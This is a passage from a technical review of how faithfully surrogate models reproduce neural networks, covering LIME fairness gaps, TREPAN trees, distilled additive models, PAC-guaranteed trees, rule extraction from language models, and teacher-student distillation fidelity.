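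They also trained the law-student network to treat racial groups more equally. The tree's gap in agreement then fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, but its gap in AUROC rose from 5.8 to 7.0. Part of the improvement in agreement may have come from the network's predictions becoming more uniform. When they pushed the network still closer to equal treatment, it predicted a pass for over 99% of students, and a surrogate that always answered "pass" would match such a network almost perfectly for every group.

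Why rebalancing achieved so little became clearer two years later. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, generated 20,000 artificial people, which let them vary one possible cause at a time, and used LIME to explain models trained on them. They reported the largest gap in agreement for each cause:

| Possible cause | Largest gap (points) |
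|---|---|
| Few training examples from one group | 1.6 |
| A feature missing from the network's input | 1.6 |
| Unrepresentative training examples from one group | 4.5 |
| A feature that affects the outcome differently in each group | 27.6 |

When the network did not receive group membership as an input, raising the smaller group's share of the training data from 5% to 50% left the gap at 0.19 points. The gaps were by far the largest when the same feature had different effects in the two groups. In the most extreme version, a feature that raised one group's chance of a positive outcome lowered the other's three times as strongly. A flexible network can learn this interaction between the feature and group membership, but LIME's linear surrogate can give a feature only one effect around each input, and extra examples don't remove that limit.

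Mhasawade and colleagues found smaller gaps on real census records, where they trained on equal numbers of men and women. LIME's agreement with the neural networks still differed between the sexes by about seven or eight points. They also found that working hours affected income differently for men and women, as in the simulation, but real groups differ in many other ways too.

*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) isolates the effect of gender by comparing explanations for pairs of sentences that are identical apart from words such as "she" and "he", so the sentences' topic can't account for any difference in faithfulness. This design suits text better than loan records, where changing an applicant's recorded sex leaves many correlated features unchanged. Some gaps in faithfulness between groups may persist whatever the training method. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence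 (AI)* (2026), a survey, suggests that gaps caused by differences in the data may remain unless the process that produces the data changes.

The harm from these gaps depends on how people use the explanations. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who sees a network's prediction of whether each applicant will pass the bar exam and an explanation of that prediction. As the fidelity gap between men and women grew, so did the gap in the quality of the officer's decisions. They estimated that unequal explanations could cause more than 200 wrong decisions among the roughly 60,000 people who apply to US law schools each year. But they based the officer's responses to explanations on experiments with a different task, so the estimate is only illustrative.

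For a local surrogate, the inputs close to the one being explained are also an important subgroup, though a small one. Burger's surrogates were least faithful on these inputs. Burger also checked the explained inputs themselves, where the network gave each class a probability of about 0.5. The surrogates' probabilities were off by 0.19 on average, so they were typically something like 0.3 or 0.7. Fitting the surrogates to the network's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions barely helped.

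### The network's advantage

People usually choose a neural network because it predicts better than something simpler. Eshbaugh, in a 2025 paper revised in 2026, presents evidence that a surrogate with high R-squared can lack this advantage. He measures fidelity with a "linearity score", which is the R-squared between a network and the linear model that best imitates it. A score of 1 means the network's outputs are a linear function of its inputs. As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on the wavy curve x sin(x) between −4 and 4, with some noise added. The network fitted the curve well, with an R-squared of 0.98. The linearity score was −0.01, because the curve is symmetrical about zero and the best straight line through it is therefore flat.

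The main example uses data on medical insurance costs. Eshbaugh compared three models: a neural network, a linear surrogate trained to imitate it, and a linear baseline trained on the real costs.

| Model | R-squared against real costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear baseline | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate | 0.67 |

The linearity score was 0.92, so the surrogate reproduced 92% of the variance in the network's outputs. But it predicted real costs less accurately than the baseline, which had learned nothing from the network. Eshbaugh concludes that the network's advantage comes from the part of its behaviour that the surrogate misses.

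The comparison with the baseline is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The following calculation does not appear in the paper. It assumes that all the models are fitted and scored on one sample, and that the linear ones are fitted by least squares. Least squares splits any set of values into a part that a linear formula can produce from the features, written L, and a remainder that is uncorrelated with every feature. If y is the real cost, the baseline is b = L(y) and the surrogate is g = L(f). The surrogate's error is then

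$$y - g = (y - b) + L(y - f)$$

The first term on the right is a remainder and the second is linear, so they are uncorrelated and their squares add. Dividing by the total variation in y gives

$$R^2(g) = R^2(b) - \frac{\sum L(y-f)^2}{\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}$$

The surrogate scores lower than the baseline by exactly the linear part of the network's error. That part is 0.11 (0.78 − 0.67) of a total error of 0.13 (1 − 0.87).

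No linear surrogate could therefore have beaten the baseline, whatever the network was like. The surrogate did worse only because it copied mistakes from the network. The nonlinear behaviour it missed doesn't explain the gap, since the baseline lacks that behaviour too.

The broader conclusion still holds, and the same calculation strengthens it. The network's nonlinear part reduced the error by 0.20, from the baseline's 0.22 to 0.02, but its linear mistakes added back 0.11, leaving the net advantage of 0.09 shown in the table. Everything the network did better than a linear model was therefore in the 8% of variance that the surrogate did not reproduce.

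However, if 0.11 of the network's 0.13 error was linear, a linear correction would have raised its R-squared to about 0.98. That is implausibly high for medical costs, which depend partly on accidents and illnesses that nobody can predict from features such as age and smoking. More likely, the models were fitted on one sample and scored on another, in which case the equation holds only approximately and chance may account for some of the deficit. According to the abstract, surrogates did worse than baselines "in several cases", but the insurance data are the only clear case in the revised paper.

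A better test would measure fidelity against what a simple model can learn without the network. Burger's skill score allows this because its reference can be any predictor. If the reference is a constant guess, a surrogate gets credit for everything the network has in common with simpler models. A surrogate that behaves just like the linear baseline scores zero when that baseline is the reference.

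In another experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income distribution. The test then covered that range and the two ends that training had left out. The errors below are root mean squared errors against the real prices:

| Income range | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
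| Middle 80% | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Top 10% | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The linearity score, which measures fidelity, was nearly the same for the middle and top ranges. But the surrogate predicted prices much less accurately than the network in the middle range and more accurately in the top range. The score therefore did not reflect that the network itself had become unreliable at the top. The surrogate's greater accuracy there means it failed to reproduce some of the network's largest errors.

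Eshbaugh attributes the low score at the bottom to the network behaving in a highly nonlinear way there. The score could also be low because the predicted prices span a narrower range, which would lower R-squared as in the suburb example. Knowing how far the surrogate's predictions are from the network's would help distinguish these explanations, but the published errors compare each model only with the real prices.

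## How faithful are extracted trees, rules and additive models?

Published fidelity scores for readable surrogates range from under 20% to 100%. Much of the spread comes from how hard the network's task is to describe in a few rules and from the inputs used to fit the surrogate. Early results concern small networks with a few dozen features, while recent ones include language models.

### TREPAN

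The heart-disease and promoter trees described earlier came from TREPAN, an algorithm that Craven and Shavlik published in 1995. Ordinary tree-building algorithms divide a fixed set of examples at every branch, so they choose the lower tests from very few examples. TREPAN avoids this shortage by using the network as an oracle: it can make up a new input at any point and run the network to get a label. It works as follows:

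1. Run the network on the training examples and label them with its answers. Start with a tree that consists of a single leaf.
2. Pick the leaf with the largest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree matches the network.
3. Assemble at least 1,000 inputs that would arrive at this leaf, making up new ones if there are too few examples. For each new input, draw every feature's value separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the tests on the path to the leaf.
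4. Find the single test that best separates the network's answers on these inputs. Then try adding conditions to form an m-of-n test, which an input passes if it meets at least m of the n conditions.
5. Split the leaf with this test. Close any new leaf where the network almost always gives the same answer, and return to step 2 until no open leaves remain or the tree has 15 tests.

The quantity in step 2 is the leaf's contribution to the tree's overall disagreement with the network. If 40% of inputs reach a leaf where the tree has 95% fidelity, that leaf contributes 2 percentage points. A leaf with 10% of the inputs and 70% fidelity contributes 3, so TREPAN splits it first. This order raises average fidelity efficiently, but it leaves rare inputs until last. A leaf that receives one input in 10,000 contributes at most 0.01 points, and the tree will usually reach its size limit before TREPAN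 splits that leaf.

The m-of-n tests keep the trees short by combining several conditions in each test. A lender might require applicants to meet at least two of three conditions: a high income, no missed payments and five years in the same job. An ordinary tree would need five single-condition tests to check this.

TREPAN closes a leaf only when there is 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs reaching it get the same answer. By the formula for rare disagreements, about 59 identical answers in a row are enough. Exceptions may still make up nearly 5% of the closed leaf's inputs.

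Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks. The figures are averages over several divisions of the data into training and test cases:

| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Fidelity | Tests in tree | Conditions in tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 20.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 23.8 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 36.0 |
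| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.8 |

The experiment had no control of the kind that Stanton and colleagues later introduced, but the accuracies allow a partial check. On the heart-disease data, the standard algorithm C4.5, trained on the true labels, built trees that were 71.0% accurate, while the networks were 84.5% accurate. Models with those accuracies can agree on at most 86.5% of cases. TREPAN's trees agreed with the networks more often than that, so they were certainly more faithful than C4.5's. On the other three tasks, the equivalent limit is higher than TREPAN's score, so C4.5's trees might have matched the networks just as well. They would have been harder to read in at least one case, since C4.5 needed 155 tests for the protein-coding data.

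TREPAN's made-up inputs can be unrealistic because it draws each feature separately, which loses the correlations between features. If 20% of loan applicants are retired and 30% are under 30, about 6% of the made-up applicants will be retired people under 30, even if the real data contain none. The tree may use some of its 15 tests on such inputs. The fidelity scores come from real test cases, so they reflect any fidelity the tree loses this way, but they don't measure how well it matches the network on the unrealistic inputs.

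### Additive models

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, fitted additive models to networks by minimising the average squared difference between their outputs:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(F(x^t) - h_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{p} h_i(x_i^t)\Big)^2$$

F(x<sup>t</sup>) is the network's raw output for the t-th of T training examples, h<sub>0</sub> is a constant, and h<sub>i</sub> is the curve for feature i. Each feature has one graph, which shows how much each value of the feature adds to or subtracts from the output.

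To check that the curves describe the network, the researchers added 1 to the recorded bike rentals whenever humidity was between 55 and 65, trained a new network on the altered data and distilled it. The surrogate's humidity curve then had a bump in that range.

They also compared distillation with three other ways of getting a curve for each feature. Partial dependence sets the feature to one value in every example, averages the network's outputs, and repeats this for other values. The other two methods take local explanations, from SHAP or from the network's gradients, and average them over all examples that share a value. The table gives the root mean squared difference from the network's output, so lower is better:

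| Data | Distilled additive model | Partial dependence | Averaged SHAP | Averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| Loan risk scores | 1.71 | 3.85 | 4.83 | 5.93 |
| Telescope signals | 1.75 | 3.17 | 2.15 | 2.93 |
| Pneumonia patients | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Credit applications | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The distilled models came closest to the network on all five datasets, as expected, since only distillation minimises this error directly. They could still be far from it. On bike rentals, the surrogate's error against the network was 0.92, more than twice the network's own error of 0.38 against the real figures. A much smaller network, with eight hidden units, was easier to imitate, and the surrogate's error against it was 0.64. But that network also predicted rentals less accurately, with an error of 0.60.

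### What additive models miss

Additive surrogates fail because of interactions. The network that Eshbaugh trained on x sin(x) defeated a linear surrogate, but an additive one could match it exactly, because a single feature has nothing to interact with. With two features, a small example shows how much can go wrong. Suppose a network computes

$$F = x_1 + x_2 + 0.5\,x_1x_2$$

where x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The product x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> is uncorrelated with anything that depends on only one of the features, so the best additive surrogate leaves it out and computes g = x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>.

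| x<sub>1</sub> | x<sub>2</sub> | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.5 | −2 |

The three terms of F have variances of 1, 1 and 0.25, so the surrogate's R-squared is 2/2.25, or 0.89. The surrogate gives x<sub>1</sub> a constant slope of 1, but the slope in the network is 1 + 0.5x<sub>2</sub>, which is 1.5 when x<sub>2</sub> is +1 and 0.5 when x<sub>2</sub> is −1. The surrogate's slope for x<sub>1</sub> is therefore wrong on every input, despite the high R-squared.

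An additive surrogate can even get the direction of a feature's effect wrong. If F = 0.5x<sub>1</sub> + 3x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>, the best additive surrogate has an R-squared of 0.90, and its output always rises with x<sub>1</sub>. But the network's output falls as x<sub>1</sub> rises whenever x<sub>2</sub> is −1, which is half the time. If F = x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>, the R-squared is 0 and both of the surrogate's curves are flat, as if neither feature mattered, although changing the sign of either one reverses the sign of the network's output.

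Tan and colleagues saw the same thing in a trained network. When they added x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> to the formula that generated their artificial data, the distilled curve for x<sub>2</sub> did not change.

Interactions also explain much of the error on bike rentals. Rentals peak from 7 to 9 a.m. and 5 to 7 p.m. on working days, and from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. at weekends. An additive surrogate has a single curve for the time of day, which can shift up or down at weekends but can't change shape. When Tan and colleagues added a term for each pair of features, the surrogate's error against the real rentals fell from 0.98 to 0.60. The drawback is that each pair needs its own two-dimensional graph.

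Lenders expected the network's output to fall with the number of months since an applicant last opened an account, but in the credit data the curve for this feature rose. Tan and colleagues then varied the feature in the network's inputs and found that the output rose for 70% of applicants. The curve was right about the average effect but would have been wrong for the other 30%.

The researchers later revised the paper and retitled it *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, first posted in 2018). They point out that a network with interactions has no unique additive explanation, because methods differ in how they divide the interactions among the features. Surrogates that can represent interactions, such as trees, tended to be more faithful. But in a user study, machine learning practitioners made better use of the additive explanations.

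### Trees with a guarantee

Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, used learning theory to calculate in advance how many queries it takes to extract a faithful tree. The tree is guaranteed to be "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it disagrees with the network on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

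The earlier formula for ruling out a rate of disagreement assumed that the builder had settled on a surrogate before seeing the test inputs. Here the builder uses the same inputs to choose the tree, and so has to allow for every tree that they might have chosen. If there are |H| possible trees, and the chosen one matches the network on all m inputs, the guarantee holds when

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|H|}{\delta}$$

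This is the earlier formula with δ divided by |H|. For trees with 10 tests, Ozaki and colleagues put |H| at 10<sup>22</sup>. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the builder needs 265 inputs. Lowering ε to 0.01 raises this to about 5,300, which most networks can still process with little compute. Finding a small tree that matches the network on all 5,300 is harder.

Since small trees rarely match perfectly, Ozaki and colleagues extended the result to trees that make up to k mistakes on the sample. With k = 10 and the same ε and δ, they used 409 inputs. Their general formula requires too few inputs when ε is very small. For example, with two possible trees, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and k = 0, it requires none. However, calculating the probabilities directly confirms the guarantee for the 409-input case.

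They applied the method to four BERT-family language models, which fill in missing words. Each input was a sentence such as "[blank] was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer", and the tree had to predict whether the model would rate "she" or "he" as more likely. Trees built from 409 inputs disagreed with the models on 0.9% to 5.6% of sentences, so fidelity was at least 94.4%, well above the guaranteed 80%. The most common rule in the trees was that a nurse is "she".

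The guarantee requires the sampled inputs to be independent draws from the distribution on which people will use the tree, so it covers only sentences built from this template. Ozaki and colleagues also assume that one of the possible trees reproduces the network exactly. If no such tree exists, the search may fail, but the guarantee still holds for any tree that makes few enough mistakes on the sample. The guarantee was unnecessary here because the template allows only 360 sentences, and the researchers could run the models on all of them.

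For some models, a simplified version can be guaranteed to match the original exactly. In 2020, Vidal and Schiffer showed how to turn a model made of many decision trees into a single tree that gives the same answer on every possible input, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026).

### Surrogates built without data

An outside auditor may have a network's weights but not its training data, which may be confidential. *Explaining neural networks without access to training data* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2024) addresses this situation with the I-Net, a neural network that takes another network's weights as input and produces a decision tree. To train an I-Net, the researchers generated many artificial datasets, trained a network on each, and adjusted the I-Net until its trees matched those networks. The I-Net can then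 produce a tree for a new network without querying it.

On eight real datasets, mostly medical and financial, the I-Net's trees matched the networks on 86.2% of test cases on average. The alternative, fitting a tree to the network's outputs on random inputs, averaged 73.2% with the best of three sampling methods. Soft trees, which weigh all the features at every branch and are harder to read, reached 92.1% with an I-Net and 82.8% with the best sampling method.

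Random queries can be misleading. On a dataset of credit-card defaults in Taiwan, a tree fitted to random queries matched the network on 82.7% of those queries but only 25.3% of real clients. An auditor without the real data would have seen only the higher figure. The tree first split clients by whether they had paid more than 373,000 in a particular month, but only 6 of the 30,000 real clients had paid that much.

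The I-Net's tree scored 75.8% on the real clients, only about a point more than a surrogate that always predicted "no default" would score. The other tree scored 25.3% by predicting a default for almost every client, so the network must predict a default for about 25% of clients, and always predicting "no default" would score about 74.7%.

### Rules and formulas from recent networks

Recent work has extended rule extraction to language models. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, extracted rules from small language models trained to classify text. Rules about which words appear in a text do badly here, because the classifiers also respond to meaning. J-Miner instead uses a technique that translates the model's internal activity into related words. For one negative review, the words "worse" and "amazing" were active inside the model although neither was in the text. J-Miner selects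 the words whose activity best separates the classifier's answers. It then fits either a logical rule with at most five conditions or a scorecard that gives each of 16 words a weight. The table shows the share of new texts on which each surrogate matched the classifier:

| Task | Five-condition rule | 16-word scorecard | Scorecard using words in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 98.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% |
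| Formality | 94.0% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| Toxicity | 89.5% | 90.5% | 61.0% |
| Film reviews | 83.3% | 89.5% | 69.8% |
| Sentiment | 81.8% | 84.3% | 62.3% |
| Sarcasm | 69.3% | 75.0% | 66.3% |

Fidelity varied more with the task than with the size of the surrogate. Averaged over the six tasks, it rose 12 points, from 76.7% with one word to 81.1% with two and 88.8% with 16. With 16 words, fidelity differed by 23 points between the spam and sarcasm tasks.

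The scorecards were much less faithful where the classifiers were wrong. On 281 such texts, they matched the classifier's answer 66.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gao and colleagues also refitted the weights to the true labels, keeping the same words. Average fidelity hardly changed, at 88.7%, and the scorecards still repeated 63.7% of the errors. Most of the agreement therefore reflects the information the words carry about the task, although the classifier's answers had determined which words to use. The scorecards also depend on the classifier to supply the word activity, so they describe how it gets from that activity to an answer, but not how it computes the activity from the text.

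The choice of test data matters just as much for larger models. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) extracted rules from two language models that flag harmful text. The rules weigh concepts against each other, such as a request to make a weapon against a video game setting. Fidelity ranged from 57% to 98% depending on the dataset. The rules scored 97% and 98% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, where a surrogate that flagged everything would probably also do well. The lowest score, 57%, was for one of the models on OpenAI's moderation data, where a simpler word-based method scored 68%.

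A larger surrogate is not always more faithful than a smaller one produced by a different method. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) compares two ways of extracting rules from a simple type of network that classifies items by their links to others. On PubMed, a set of linked medical papers, the new method reached 99.9% fidelity with 31 rules, while a rival reached 69.7% with 153. Sometimes a network's behaviour is simple. *Explaining Deep Network Classification of Matrices* (2025) describes a tree no bigger than TREPAN's limit, fitted to a network that sorts 7-by-7 grids of numbers into two classes. The tree used two of the 73 available features. The researchers draw their conclusion only for grids filled with random numbers, so other grids might need more features.

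A mathematical formula can be an even more compact surrogate. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) recorded the inputs and outputs of parts of a network and searched for formulas that fit them. From networks trained on the motion of particles, they recovered the exact laws for the forces between them. This worked because each network had a part that could only compute the force between two particles. The search becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Many networks also spread a single function over several parts, so no part has a meaningful formula.

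A formula can also describe a system well without faithfully reproducing the network. In another experiment, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer used formulas to replace part of a network that predicted a chaotic system. On 200 new trajectories, the version with formulas predicted much better than the original, so it did not reproduce the original's errors.

Dhar (2025), in *Teaching the Teacher*, attributes many poor formulas to the irregular functions that networks learn, and proposes training networks to be smoother. However, the resulting formula describes the smoother network, so it doesn't help explain a network already in use. In *Graph Symbolic Distillation* (2026), which covers networks for chemistry and materials science, adding terms to a formula could bring it closer to the network's internal steps without improving its predictions on new data. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention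 Features in Transformers* (2025), fairly simple rules approximated some internal features of language models reasonably well, but others were hard to capture in concise rules.

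## Does a distilled neural network behave like its teacher?

A small tree or an additive model can fail to match a network because it cannot represent what the network does. A student with the same design as its teacher could match it exactly by having the same weights, so any disagreement between the two must come from training. On some standard image tasks, such students disagree with their teachers on a fifth or more of new images.

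### The distillation loss

Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a number called the loss. The usual distillation loss has two parts:

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{KD}}$$

$$L_{\text{label}} = -\ln q_c(1), \qquad L_{\text{KD}} = -T^2\sum_j p_j(T)\,\ln q_j(T)$$

Here p<sub>j</sub>(T) and q<sub>j</sub>(T) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to class j at temperature T, and c is the correct class. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the true labels count.

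L<sub>KD</sub> is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. For any other student, the loss is higher by T² times the KL divergence between the two distributions. The factor T² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures.

The earlier example of three classes with scores of 9, 4 and 1 shows the effect of temperature. Suppose a student gets the top class right but swaps the scores of the two wrong classes. At T = 1, the swap adds only 0.019 to the loss, so training does little to correct it. At T = 5, it adds 1.59, about 80 times as much.

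In their main experiments, Stanton and colleagues set α to 0 so that the true labels could not cause the student to differ from the teacher.

### Students with the same design as the teacher

Stanton and colleagues began with an easy case. They trained a teacher, the small digit-reading network LeNet-5, on only 200 MNIST images, which left it 84% to 86% accurate. With the full training set, every network would have been over 99% accurate, so any two would have agreed on almost every digit. They then distilled the teacher into a student with the same architecture, using all 60,000 MNIST training images and up to about 700,000 other images of handwritten characters. With enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test digits. The teacher was wrong about roughly 15% of those digits, so the student must have repeated more than nine in ten of its mistakes.

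The same procedure worked much less well on CIFAR-100, a harder task that involves sorting small photographs into 100 classes. The researchers trained one ResNet-56, an image network with 56 layers, to imitate another. The two agreed on fewer than 80% of test images, even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images to the training data. When the teacher was instead five ResNet-56 networks with averaged probabilities, the most faithful student agreed with it on about 86%. Averaging smooths out some of the quirks of the individual networks, which may be why the group was easier to match.

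### Capacity, data and optimisation

The ResNet-56 student can't have been too small to copy its teacher, because the two networks were the same size. Making the student larger also had very little effect when the teacher was a group of networks. Stanton and colleagues found similarly low fidelity with another family of image networks, with a larger collection of photographs and with film reviews.

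The student may instead have seen too few examples, or the wrong ones, to learn how the teacher behaves on other inputs. The researchers therefore added altered images to the training data. The best method, blending pairs of photographs, produced the 86% figure. Ordinary crops and flips gave 84.5% at the same temperature, less than two points lower. Adding random noise or images from an unrelated source made the student less faithful.

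They also tested whether it mattered that the student trained on the teacher's own training images, on which a network behaves unusually. They split CIFAR-100's training images in half, trained teachers on one half, and distilled students on the same half, the other half or both. Students distilled only on the half the teacher hadn't trained on were more faithful than those distilled only on the teacher's half. But even the highest agreement between student and teacher in this experiment was about 85%.

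The remaining possibility was optimisation, the search for weights with a low loss. If the search succeeds, the student should at least match the teacher on the images used for distillation. The ResNet-56 students almost matched the teacher with crops and flips. Agreement fell to 95% with 50,000 synthetic images, and was between 80% and 90% with rotations, vertical flips or colour changes. Combining these three alterations lowered it to 60% when the teacher was a single network.

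Yet the students trained on the combined alterations agreed with their teachers on test images more often than some students that had matched their teachers better on the training images. A student needs varied examples to learn how the teacher behaves on new images, but more varied examples also make the teacher harder to match during training.

Stanton and colleagues studied the search itself with a smaller network, ResNet-20, which failed to match its teacher on the training images even with crops and flips. It agreed with its teacher on 79% of those images after 300 epochs, or passes through the data, and on 83.3% after 5,000 epochs, at least ten times the usual amount of training. The last 4,000 epochs added only about two percentage points. A different optimisation method, Adam, did worse.

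The researchers then gave the student a head start. They set its starting weights to

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{random}}$$

where λ is the teacher's share of the mixture. With λ at 0.25 or below, the student settled on weights that disagreed substantially with the teacher. At 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. A perfect solution existed all along, but the search found it only from nearby.

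This is strong evidence that optimisation was the main obstacle for ResNet-20. It doesn't show that every search method would fail, and Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that much longer training might eventually succeed. The head start doesn't help someone who wants a simpler model, because it requires a student of the same design and a good part of the teacher's finished weights.

Starting the student from the weights the teacher had before its own training did not increase its agreement with the teacher on test images, which was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% when the student started from random weights. This did make the two networks' internal activity slightly more alike.

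### When a less faithful student is more accurate

As in the loan example, a student can beat its teacher only by disagreeing with it. The difference in their accuracy depends on who is right when they disagree:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{student}} - \text{acc}_{\text{teacher}} = \Pr[\text{only the student is right}] - \Pr[\text{only the teacher is right}]$$

Suppose a teacher is 70% accurate on 100 images and its student disagrees with it on 20 of them. If only the student is right on 9 of those 20, only the teacher on 7, and neither on 4, the student is 72% accurate. Making the student agree with the teacher on every image would lower its accuracy to 70%.

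When Stanton and colleagues trained a ResNet-56 student on few images, it was more accurate than its teacher. As they added synthetic images, the student agreed with its teacher more often, and its accuracy fell towards the teacher's. One common explanation is that a student that imitates its teacher imperfectly doesn't copy some of the quirks the teacher picked up from its training data.

The relationship reversed when the teacher was a group of three networks. Copying the group more closely slightly raised the student's accuracy, because the group was considerably more accurate than a single network. The most faithful student was not always the most accurate, but it was always the best calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities came closest to how often it was right.

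Later work found a closer connection between fidelity and accuracy when the student has little data. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, trained pairs of identical students on a fraction of the teacher's training data. One student in each pair learned from the true labels and the other from the teacher's outputs. On CIFAR-100, their accuracy was:

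| Share of the teacher's training data | Student trained on labels | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 22.2% |
| 10% | 35.4% | 60.8% |
| 20% | 53.2% | 69.9% |
| 40% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| 100% | 74.4% | 76.5% |

With 40% of the data, the distilled student was as accurate as a network trained on all the labels. Softening the true labels by spreading a little probability evenly over the wrong classes raised accuracy by less than one point at every size. The student therefore benefited from the specific probabilities in the teacher's outputs, not just from their softness.

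Fidelity was always below 100% in these experiments too. But the more a distilled student's agreement with the teacher exceeded its label-trained twin's, the more its accuracy tended to exceed the twin's as well. Lanzillotta and colleagues therefore suggest that matching the teacher may cause much of the gain in accuracy.

Part of that correlation is unavoidable, though. A teacher trained on all the labels would be about 74% accurate here. By the limits given earlier, a student that is 35.4% accurate can agree with that teacher on at most 61% of images, and a student that is 60.8% accurate can agree on at most 86%. Anything that made the student more accurate would therefore have allowed more agreement, even if the student had learned nothing specific to its teacher.

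### Inherited mistakes and very small students

The teacher's mistakes are a better test of what a student has copied, because a student that had only learned the task would be less likely to repeat them. Particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce sprays of particles called jets, and classifiers pick out the few that come from a top quark. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) distilled six such classifiers into five kinds of student, most about a tenth of the teacher's size. The training loss weighted the teacher's outputs at 70% and the true labels at 30%.

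They set every classifier's threshold so that it accepted half of the real top jets, and then counted false alarms, which are other jets that it wrongly accepted. The test set contained about 200,000 of these other jets. The table gives the false alarms of one student, a plain transformer with 188,000 parameters (adjustable constants), when it trained alone and when it trained with each of three teachers:

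| Teacher | Not shared with teacher: alone | Not shared: distilled | Shared with teacher: alone | Shared: distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 185 | 87 | 329 | 372 |
| Intermediate | 253 | 88 | 261 | 283 |
| Strongest | 303 | 100 | 211 | 235 |

Distillation from the strongest teacher gave the student 24 of the teacher's false alarms and removed 203 others. The student became much more accurate overall, and the share of its false alarms that the teacher also made rose from 41% to 70%.

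All 30 teacher-student pairs showed this inheritance. It was also specific to the teacher. When two teachers disagreed about whether to accept a jet, students of the teacher that accepted it were more likely to accept it too.

The student is still an imperfect guide to the teacher's weaknesses. The distilled student repeated about three-quarters of the strongest teacher's roughly 310 false alarms, but even when trained without the teacher, the same student repeated about two-thirds. The distilled student also made 100 false alarms that the teacher did not, out of 335 in total.

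The drawback of imitating a teacher is clearest on the jets that the teacher classified worst. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the real top jets by the probability the teacher gave the right answer. In the lowest tenth, the teacher misclassified about half. A student trained without the teacher did better than the teacher on these jets, but distillation made the student repeat more of the teacher's mistakes.

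The ResNet experiments ruled out a lack of capacity for students as large as their teachers. The jet experiments reached the size at which capacity does matter. Agarwal and colleagues shrank two kinds of student and distilled them from the strongest teacher, which has 2.1 million parameters. One was the plain transformer. The other, L-GATr-slim, has the symmetries of special relativity built into its design. The figures show how many non-top jets a classifier faces for each one it wrongly accepts, so higher is better, and the teacher's figure is 644:

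| Student | Parameters | Trained alone | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1,237 | 115 | 112 |
| Transformer | 16,465 | 318 | 488 |
| Transformer | 84,449 | 373 | 557 |
| L-GATr-slim | 1,763 | 358 | 416 |
| L-GATr-slim | 20,405 | 393 | 596 |
| L-GATr-slim | 180,969 | 482 | 640 |

Fidelity followed a similar pattern to these measures of performance. After distillation, the smallest transformer was as far from the teacher in KL divergence as a copy trained without the teacher's outputs. Distillation brought the smallest L-GATr-slim, which was only slightly larger, a little closer to the teacher. How well a student can match its teacher therefore depends on more than its number of parameters, and a design that suits the task needs fewer of them.

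### Language models

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token affects the next, so a student's answers can drift from its teacher's even when their agreement per token is very high. If a student picks the teacher's token 99.9% of the time and its misses are independent, a 1,000-token answer has only a 37% chance of matching the teacher's exactly.

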